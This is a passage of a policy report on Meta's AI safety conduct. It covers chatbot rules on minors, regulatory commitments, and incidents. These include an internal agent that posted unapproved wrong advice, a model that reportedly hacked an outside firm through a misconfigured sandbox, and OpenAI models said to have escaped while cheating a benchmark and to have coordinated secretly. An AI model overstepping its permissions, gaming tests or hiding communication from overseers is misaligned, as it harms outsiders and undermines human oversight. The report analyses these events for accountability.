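Meta had also promised a model spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the Muse Spark report, Meta scored the model against an "internal behavior specification", so readers could see the scores but not the full standard. In July, Meta still used that specification, but it also published a list of behavioral principles and results on how well version 1.1 followed them, including when two principles conflicted. This fulfills part of the promise. A separate public spec would let outsiders determine in advance what a model should do, for instance when someone tries to shut it down, and then check for themselves whether it does.

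## Incidents: chatbots with minors and an agent that hacked a company

AI risk skeptics often argue that labs should deal with the harms people already suffer before preparing for superintelligence. Meta's handling of children's conversations with chatbots is a fair test of whether it follows that priority. The company published no figures on everyday content safety when it launched Muse Spark.

### What the chatbot rules allowed

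In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's body. In one example, the child was eight years old. Global News carried the findings in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

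The rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another rule against describing sexual acts to a child in role-play. But the first rule protected few of the minors on Meta's apps, because people must be at least 13 to open an account.

Other passages dealt with race and false information. The standards banned hate speech in general but allowed a chatbot to argue, on request, that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also invent a damaging story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue. Meta had long dealt with troubling material posted by users, but its chatbots could produce such material themselves. Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech at Stanford Law School, pointed out that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it.

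Annotators use written standards to judge answers during safety training, as they did for Llama 2. If Meta trained its chatbots in a similar way, annotators who followed the standards had no clear reason to reject a romantic reply to a child, so safety training could have left that behavior in place. But the standards also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and annotators may have chosen better answers when they were available.

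Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

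The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages. The three departments that approved Meta's rules could have missed an error if each reviewer skimmed the examples outside their own field, but the report gave the company about four months to check the rules before Reuters asked about them.

### Zuckerberg's part in the decision

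Documents from a lawsuit in New Mexico make a simple error a less likely explanation. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. A filing that became public in January 2026 included staff emails and messages from early 2024, around the time Meta launched its AI companions. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes these emails and messages.

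Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block such chatbots. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of Meta's AI companions, and asked whether the company wanted its products to "be known for" that.

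Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of this advice. According to a message from February 2024, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship", according to a summary of a February 20 meeting. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers in the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

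All of this evidence is second-hand. The state chose which documents to cite, and none contains a message from Zuckerberg. Managers also sometimes invoke a chief executive to end an argument. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg restricting explicit chatbots. But the position that colleagues attributed to Zuckerberg in February 2024 resembles the rules Reuters found eighteen months later, which barred explicit material for minors but allowed romance. This suggests that the rules followed a decision.

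If the accounts are accurate, a leader's belief about free expression weakened Meta's safeguards, and that belief had little to do with superintelligence. It also applies poorly to chatbots, for the reason Douek gave. A chatbot that declines to flirt with a 14-year-old does not silence anyone the way a social network does when it deletes a person's post. LeCun did not work on products or policies and probably had no part in the decision.

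A company that put present harms first should have handled this case well, but the doubts Meta's leaders had about distant dangers do not seem to have made the company more careful here. The harm was easy to foresee, Meta's specialists did foresee it, and many states were already suing the company over its treatment of children. The specialists could advise but not block the launch, much like the Responsible AI team that Meta had recently broken up.

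Labs whose leaders worry more about AI risk have also been accused of failing young users. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son. The allegation concerns a product that gave harmful advice alongside links to expert help. Meta's case is unusual because the company had approved its chatbots' behavior in writing.

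### Limits on teenagers' access

Meta announced parental controls on October 17, 2025, about nineteen months after Zuckerberg reportedly rejected them. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) said that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Wang planned to introduce the controls early in 2026, starting with Instagram in four English-speaking countries.

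The post also listed existing protections. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, on topics such as sports and education, and the characters were not supposed to discuss self-harm or eating disorders in ways unsuitable for teenagers. Meta used software to identify users who had registered as adults but were probably teenagers. Meta did not publish how often the software was right or how often characters broke the rules, so parents could not check how well the protections worked.

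On January 23, 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta added a note to the October post saying that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide within weeks, until it had built a new version with the controls included. The pause covered users who said they were teenagers and users Meta suspected were teenagers. Both groups could still use the Meta AI assistant. Meta gave no date for the characters' return. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported the change on January 26, the same day the New Mexico documents became public.

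Meta attributed the pause to product development, but the timing suggests that legal pressure also mattered, since the New Mexico trial was due to begin the next month. A worldwide pause protects teenagers better than a setting many parents would never find. The pause came about two years after the companions launched and nine months after the Wall Street Journal's report.

Meta had to correct a reassurance from Mosseri and Wang, who had written that film ratings for ages 13 and up inspired the AI's answers to teenagers. In April 2026, after reaching an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the film industry group behind those ratings, Meta added that the MPA had not helped with its content settings, rated anything on Instagram or endorsed the result.

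### Inquiries into the chatbots

Officials responded to the Reuters report within days. In a letter his office published, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts complained that Meta had revised its rules only because of the report. He cited a letter about chatbots that he had sent Zuckerberg in September 2023, before Meta's decisions on companions in early 2024, so the company had heard concerns from outside as well as from its staff.

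The Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Meta AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbots, and the start-up Character.AI over allegations that the companies misled people into thinking their chatbots were mental health tools (Capriel, 2025, *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*). This complaint is separate from the one about romance with minors. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating by January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Meta Temporarily Blocks Teens From Its AI Characters Worldwide*. The Illinois attorney general helped lead a group of states that asked the major AI companies to keep their chatbots from having sexual conversations with children.

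### The social media cases

The large sums Meta faces over young users come from cases about the design of Facebook and Instagram. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) covers the first three in this table, and Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) covers the fourth.

| Outcome in 2026 | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury verdict, March | Meta and YouTube negligently designed apps that harmed young people | $6 million from the two companies |
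| New Mexico jury verdict | 75,000 violations of a state law on unfair business practices | $375 million |
| New Mexico judge's ruling, August | Features such as endless scrolling and autoplay created a public nuisance | $567 million |
| Settlement with state attorneys general, August | Compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram by young people | Up to $17.1 billion |

Meta said it would appeal the Los Angeles verdict and the New Mexico judge's ruling. It admitted no wrongdoing in the $17.1 billion settlement, about $5 billion of which depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. A federal judge approved the deal with 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). In October, Meta also settled with a teenager during a trial over addictive design (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*,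 2026).

New Mexico's case made the chatbot emails public, but the judge's ruling was about features of the social networks. The settlement terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also concern social media, and none is specifically about chatbots. For users under 18, they include a default limit of two hours a day, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing how many likes a post has. The limits may still reduce the time teenagers spend with chatbots inside the apps, since Meta's existing parental time limits count those conversations.

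The states also obtained an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, raw data and internal documents and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta's April 2026 framework for frontier models lacks this kind of scrutiny. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, which would prevent parents from seeing the evidence. An auditor with the same access to Meta's AI work might have found the chatbot standards before a reporter did.

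On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected state attorneys general to put more pressure on chatbot developers. The design cases have probably made carelessness about teenagers much more expensive for Meta than it looked in early 2024.

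### Wrong advice from an internal agent

Meta's own staff were the first people affected by a failure of one of its agents in 2026. In March, an AI agent that the company used internally analyzed a question on a forum and posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and gave people wider access to company and user-related data for about two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*.

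Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had taken no technical action beyond posting inaccurate guidance. It attributed the exposure to changes a person made afterwards. This account is accurate but incomplete, because the agent had also skipped an approval step in which someone could have caught the mistake. Restricting an agent to giving advice offers little protection if employees follow the advice without checking it.

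The March case is a small example of how staff who depend on AI might start to lose oversight of it. Meta listed that loss of oversight as an emerging risk in its revised framework a few weeks later. The case isn't evidence that the leaders' views on AI risk caused the mistake, because a company full of people worried about AI could make the same one if it deployed agents widely.

### The breach in August 2026

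On August 5, 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another organization during a cybersecurity test. In such tests, a model tries to break into practice targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated. Irregular, the company that had tested earlier Muse models for hacking skills, had set up this sandbox incorrectly, leaving the model with internet access.

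Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its AI model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta said it was investigating but, in the quoted statement, did not name the model or the victim.

The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July, and that it had made changes to the victim's internal systems. This matters because altering a company's systems may do lasting damage, while merely gaining access may not. The *Muse Spark 1.1* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, qualifies the model's name with "reportedly."

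Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. It denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", said no problems remained open, and promised a paper on running such tests securely. Irregular had an interest in making the incident sound minor, but its account matches Meta's on the central point that the model did not have to break out of the sandbox, because nothing was keeping it off the internet.

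The attack's lack of sophistication is only partly reassuring. Muse Spark 1.1 had almost never completed Irregular's long hacking scenarios, yet it got into a real organization's systems, if The Information is right. Organizations vary widely in how well they protect themselves, and a model on the open internet may come across a weak one. A low score against well-designed practice targets is therefore a poor measure of the harm a model could do to the least protected companies.

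It is harder to establish whether the model recognized that it was attacking a real server. If its instructions were to attack the machines in the exercise, it may have mistaken the server for one of them, which would make the breach mainly the testers' fault. It may instead have recognized that it had left the exercise and continued because that helped it finish the task. This would be more worrying, because better isolation would stop that particular attack but leave the model just as willing to attack outsiders.

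### The senator's questions

Two days later Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, wrote to Zuckerberg requesting the model's full instructions and complete transcripts of its reasoning and actions, which could settle this (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). She also asked whether Meta had rerun the test under different conditions to find out why the model behaved as it did.

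Other questions concerned Meta's controls:

- Who at Meta may approve running a model with fewer refusals of hacking requests?
- Did anyone monitor the test in real time, and why did automated systems fail to stop the attack promptly?
- When did Meta discover the breach, and when did it tell the victim and any federal agency?
- Had any other Meta model gained unauthorized access to outside systems?

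She also asked for the results of tests for copying weights, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. Meta's framework sets no thresholds for these behaviors. She asked Meta to reply by September 7.

The letter attributes the model's name to the company's disclosure, although Reuters attributed it to The Information. It also describes the incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access". By Meta's and Irregular's accounts, that is wrong for Meta's model, which had access because of a human error.

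Her criticism of the sandbox is valid even without that claim. When Meta tests a model without its safeguards, the sandbox becomes the main protection for outsiders, and a single wrong setting can remove it. An independent system that cut the connection when it detected unexpected traffic would have given Irregular and Meta a second chance to contain the model.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, made a similar criticism of all three labs in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). She was "taken aback" by how long they took to notice and by the lack of real-time monitoring. Meta's framework addresses the danger that a model will evade or disable its monitors, but a model can go unnoticed without doing either if nobody is watching it closely.

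### Comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was the first to disclose a breach, several weeks before Meta. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had hacked three organizations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | They exploited a previously unknown software flaw | Configuration error | Configuration error by Irregular |
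| Known victims | Hugging Face | Three organizations | One unnamed organization |
| How the breach became public | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic's disclosure after its own review | The Information's report, which Meta confirmed |

OpenAI's case was the most alarming of the three because its models broke out on their own while trying to cheat on a benchmark. On August 5, its researchers added that before the breach the models had been helping one another through an internal message board without the company's knowledge. Meta and Anthropic shared a more ordinary problem. When several labs rely on the same testing company, one faulty setup can put all their models on the internet. But a fault that one lab discovers can also prompt checks at the others.

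Meta gave the least detail in the first days. It told Osmonbekov that it would publish "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", which was reasonable early in an investigation. OpenAI also promised a technical report, and was still making discoveries weeks after its first announcement. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches themselves, while a news site broke Meta's story. Meta may have been preparing an announcement, but it had a commercial reason to stay silent on the day of its statement, when it launched a coding agent for businesses.

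The breach is poor evidence that skeptical leaders made Meta careless. Wang, who ran the lab, was worried about losing control of AI, and Anthropic had the same kind of failure with more victims. Meta's incident fits LeCun's view of safety fairly well, because it came from a known kind of engineering fault that people could find and correct. OpenAI's incident fits less well, because its engineers could not have fixed a vulnerability they did not know about.

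Fixing a sandbox helps only while the developer controls where the model runs. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after confirming the breach, so anyone with suitable hardware can connect a copy to the internet. Reuters reported in August that the US government would leave open-weight models out of its planned voluntary cybersecurity testing scheme.

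## The refusal of the EU code and Meta's other commitments

Governments have mostly relied on voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and Meta usually makes them. It signed some at the White House in 2023 and 2026, and at the Seoul summit in 2024. But in July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed.

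### What the code asks of developers

The code supports the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the amount in Meta's definition of frontier AI. Meta passed the Act's threshold in 2024 with the largest Llama 3 model, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

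The Act says little about how companies should do all this, so the code fills in the details. Independent experts wrote it, and Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, put the number of participants in the process at nearly 1,000. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides it into three chapters:

- Transparency: developers fill in a standard form about the model and keep it ready for regulators and for companies that build on the model.
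- Copyright: developers do not bypass paywalls when they collect training data, avoid known piracy sites, respect publishers' machine-readable requests not to copy their pages, and try to stop models from reproducing protected works.
- Safety and Security: developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks.

The safety chapter resembles the frontier frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, but it leaves them less choice about what to include. A company that signs must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk in advance, tests the model, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable with a margin for error. It must normally bring in independent evaluators. By launch, it gives a report on the model to the AI Office, the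 part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the company submits an interim one.

When Meta refused to sign the code, its own framework covered neither loss of control nor manipulation, and it still leaves out manipulation. The code's reporting deadline might have been easier to meet, since Meta published its full report on the first Muse Spark 14 business days after launch.

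### Kaplan's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on July 18, 2025. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He said Meta was refusing because the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

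The complaint about uncertainty has some basis. For example, a company can skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed, and lawyers could easily disagree about what that means. But the Act is vaguer than the code, and Meta has to obey the Act whether or not it signs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will focus enforcement on whether companies that sign follow the code, and will treat them as acting in good faith if they need time to put every measure in place. A company that refuses has to devise its own measures and persuade the AI Office that they are good enough. The Commission also published guidelines on the main legal terms the same day Kaplan made his statement. If Meta's main worry was not knowing what Europe would demand, signing would probably have helped.

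Meta may have meant a different kind of uncertainty. A signature is a public promise, and people other than the Commission could try to hold Meta to it. For instance, an author suing over training data might cite the copyright chapter as the standard Meta had accepted. Kaplan did not make this argument, but it is better than the general complaint.

His claim that the code goes beyond the Act was better supported. The Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but does not require outsiders to take part. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights, and gives companies five days to report them.

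If Meta had signed the code, it would have had a fairly clear duty to tell the AI Office within five days about its August 2026 breach of another organization, assuming the rules covered the model and the incident. Under the Act alone, Meta could argue that changing one organization's internal systems did not amount to serious harm to property.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, judged the code an adequate way to comply with the Act. A measure can be adequate and still exceed what the law requires, so this judgment does not refute Kaplan. But the extra measures apply only to companies that sign, so they are a good reason for a company's lawyers to advise against signing and a much weaker reason to think that the code will hurt Europe.

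Kaplan also shared the concern of some European chief executives that overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Signing does not seem to have held back Meta's rivals much. When Meta launched Muse Wonder in October 2026, it claimed that the model matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*), whose makers had both signed the code. The code may have slowed them, but not enough for Meta to overtake them.

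### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, and Meta is not among them. The signatories include other large American developers, as well as Amazon, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow and WRITER, and European firms such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had urged every developer to sign, saying that the code was "aligned with their needs" because they had helped design it (IAPP).

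Meta's preference for open weights does not explain the refusal very well. Mistral, which also publishes model weights, signed the code. The code also makes allowances for open weights. For example, it requires a company to protect a model's weights from theft only until the company publishes them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright rules overreach and has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. Meta could have done the same, and still could, since there is no deadline and a company can withdraw its signature at any time. So even if copyright was Meta's biggest objection, it leaves the refusal of the safety chapter unexplained.

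Meta had reason to worry about copyright. Court documents in a lawsuit by a group of authors showed that Meta had downloaded pirated books from online libraries to train its models. Three weeks before Kaplan's statement, a US judge ruled that the training was lawful on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented, but left open a claim that Meta had illegally distributed books while downloading them. A promise to avoid piracy sites would have applied to future models but drawn attention to how Meta trained earlier ones.

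The US government took Meta's side. It accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). US support made refusing less risky, but it did not persuade Meta's main American rivals to refuse too.

### What the Act requires of Meta anyway

Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing the code. It must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the code. The code therefore remains the standard for judging Meta's measures, which somewhat weakens the practical effect of refusing it. The Commission also warns that companies that have not signed the code may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

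The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, and order a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine is around $6 billion. Bertuzzi reported that companies that had signed the code could expect smaller fines.

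Models on the EU market before August 2025, including Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The Muse models came later, so the duties apply as soon as Meta offers them in the EU.

A recall would do little about an open model such as Muse Spark Open. The threat of a fine may be more useful because it gives Meta a reason to be careful before it publishes the weights. Under draft rules described by Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

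### Where the open-source exemption ends

The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation, on the theory that outsiders can examine the models themselves. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, under a genuinely open license. Qualifying developers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

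Llama would probably fail the license test. Its license requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines list restrictions based on the number of users as a reason to deny the exemption.

The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, however open their license. Constantin wrote in October that the choice between open and closed weights determines Meta's obligations in Europe for Muse Wonder. But a month earlier she had said that the exemption ends at the level where frontier models begin. The choice should therefore make little difference for a model as strong as Muse Wonder, and the same applies to Muse Spark Open.

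The exemption could help with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so Meta would reach 10²⁵ only after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹³ tokens

or about 56 trillion. Few developers have said they use that much text for a model of this size. But Meta made Muse Glimmer by training it to imitate a larger model, and the Commission may count some of the computing that the larger model used to produce training material. The arithmetic alone therefore does not settle whether Muse Glimmer is below the line.

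### Europe's cases against Meta

No case against Meta under the AI Act had become public by early December 2026. The EU has used older laws instead. In June it issued an order, concerning competition rather than safety, that requires Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp while it investigates (AFP's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026)).

A case about scam advertisements is closer to AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, says that Meta did not properly assess or reduce the risk from such ads on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the ads used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The Commission found that the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can contest the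 preliminary finding, but a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of revenue, twice the maximum for a model developer under the AI Act.

That case is relevant to the code because Meta asks regulators to trust safety measures that it chose itself. If the Commission is right, Meta documented a danger four times without doing enough about it. Meta's framework for frontier models also depends on honest risk assessment, though different staff carry it out.

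Meta continues to launch AI products in Europe. Its Muse agent, which can do tasks such as booking a trip, came out in September 2026 and reached the EU on December 7, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). British users got it only about two weeks earlier, even though Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act was probably not the main reason Europeans had to wait.

Meta accepted some supervision alongside its British launch, possibly in exchange for it. *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says that Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting while the product develops. The regulator can already enforce data protection law against Meta, so the company may have preferred an informal arrangement to a formal investigation.

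### The 2023 pledge and a test of how Meta kept it

Meta was one of seven companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on July 21, 2023 (Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023)). Among other things, the companies promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models before release, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on what their models could do.

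Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well 16 companies had kept these promises. (The lead author is Jennifer Wang of Brown University, not Meta's Alexandr Wang.) They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

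| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |

Meta satisfied 20 of the 30 questions, and the paper gives enough detail to identify seven of the ten it missed. Three were about protecting model weights, on which Meta and ten other companies scored zero. The other four were about sharing private safety information with the government, testing for every danger on the White House list, giving safety teams enough authority or resources, and helping the public understand AI. Missing the point for safety teams fits what is known about Meta's advisers, who could rarely block a launch in those years. But Meta was not unusual, since only Google and Inflection got that point.

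Meta's zero for weight security is less damning than it looks, because companies got no credit for measures they kept private, and a company that plans to release its weights has less reason to guard them. Still, the promise covered weights before release, and the first Llama model's weights had leaked only five months before Meta made the promise.

Some of the points Meta earned are also open to question, because the score measures whether a company took steps toward a promise, not whether it kept people safe. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its apps makes abuse harder to detect. In early 2024, within the period they studied, Meta was also deciding how much romance to allow between its chatbots and minors.

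It is also unclear whether the promises applied to Llama. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, and Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4. Companies that signed in September 2023 accepted a broader version, which covered any model stronger than the company's own previous best. Read literally, Meta's pledge may have required little of the company while its models trailed those of its rivals.

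### The Frontier Model Forum and Seoul

In May 2024 Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum publishes technical advice on safety and gives members a way to share information about risks. Its six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study. But some companies earned a point for sharing information because they were members, and firms that already cared about the commitments may have been more likely to join. The forum cannot punish members, and competing companies write its advice together.

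Meta made the Seoul commitments the same month and published its first framework by the agreed deadline. The promise to publish was easy to check, but the companies could choose their own thresholds, and Meta later softened the instructions for its two highest risk ratings without breaking the pledge.

### Federal testing and the 2026 accord

Meta was slower than several other AI companies to let the US government test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the government's AI institute by 2024. In May 2026 the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

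By late June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration was urging Meta to agree. The quotation in the title of Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) suggests that a deal was close, but it is unclear whether Meta ever signed. In August, Meta attended a White House meeting about a separate voluntary scheme for vetting models. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would not publish the scheme's details, so outsiders may never learn what the participants agreed to.

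Zuckerberg went further on September 29, 2026, when he and leaders from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
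2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all recently disclosed such incidents.

The accord would be a large change for Meta on paper. It calls for people who do not report to Alexandr Wang to tell directors whether the safeguards work. The April 2026 framework has no such provision. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

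The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company picks its own auditor and does not have to publish the auditor's findings.

Mascellino reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Until they settle those standards, their auditors will have no common criteria to audit against. The accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

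### California's SB 53 and Meta's political spending

Unlike the EU code, which Meta declined to sign, California's SB 53 is mandatory. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Meta's framework uses the same compute threshold to define frontier AI, another sign that Meta wrote the 2026 version partly with the law in mind.

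The law requires such a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. When it launches a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders took part in it. It must also send the state its summaries of risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

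SB 53 gives companies more freedom than the EU code does. A company chooses its own thresholds and does not have to hire outside evaluators, though it must say whether it did. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly, as mainly deaths, injuries, other catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers outside a test. Meta probably had no duty to tell California about the August breach. The law's maximum fine is $1 million, about one six-thousandth of the EU's maximum for Meta.

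Meta has tried to influence state laws. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their most powerful models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open models. LeCun, Meta's best-known skeptic, campaigned against it publicly and said it rested on imaginary dangers, so in this case his views matched the company's business interests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. When he signed the milder SB 53 a year later, Meta called it a step in the right direction.

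Around the same time, Meta began spending heavily on state elections. In August 2025 it announced a California super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. In September it launched a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state politicians who favor light regulation of AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year.

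That spending is 65 times the maximum SB 53 fine, so Meta was presumably more concerned about laws that states might pass next. Meta argues publicly that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down. A single federal law could solve that problem, but the spending would also help Meta if no federal law followed and the states regulated less.

### What Meta accepts and what it refuses

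| Commitment | Who wrote it | Who checks | Copyright rules | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | US government and companies | Nobody | No | Accepted |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies | Members themselves | No | Joined in 2024 |
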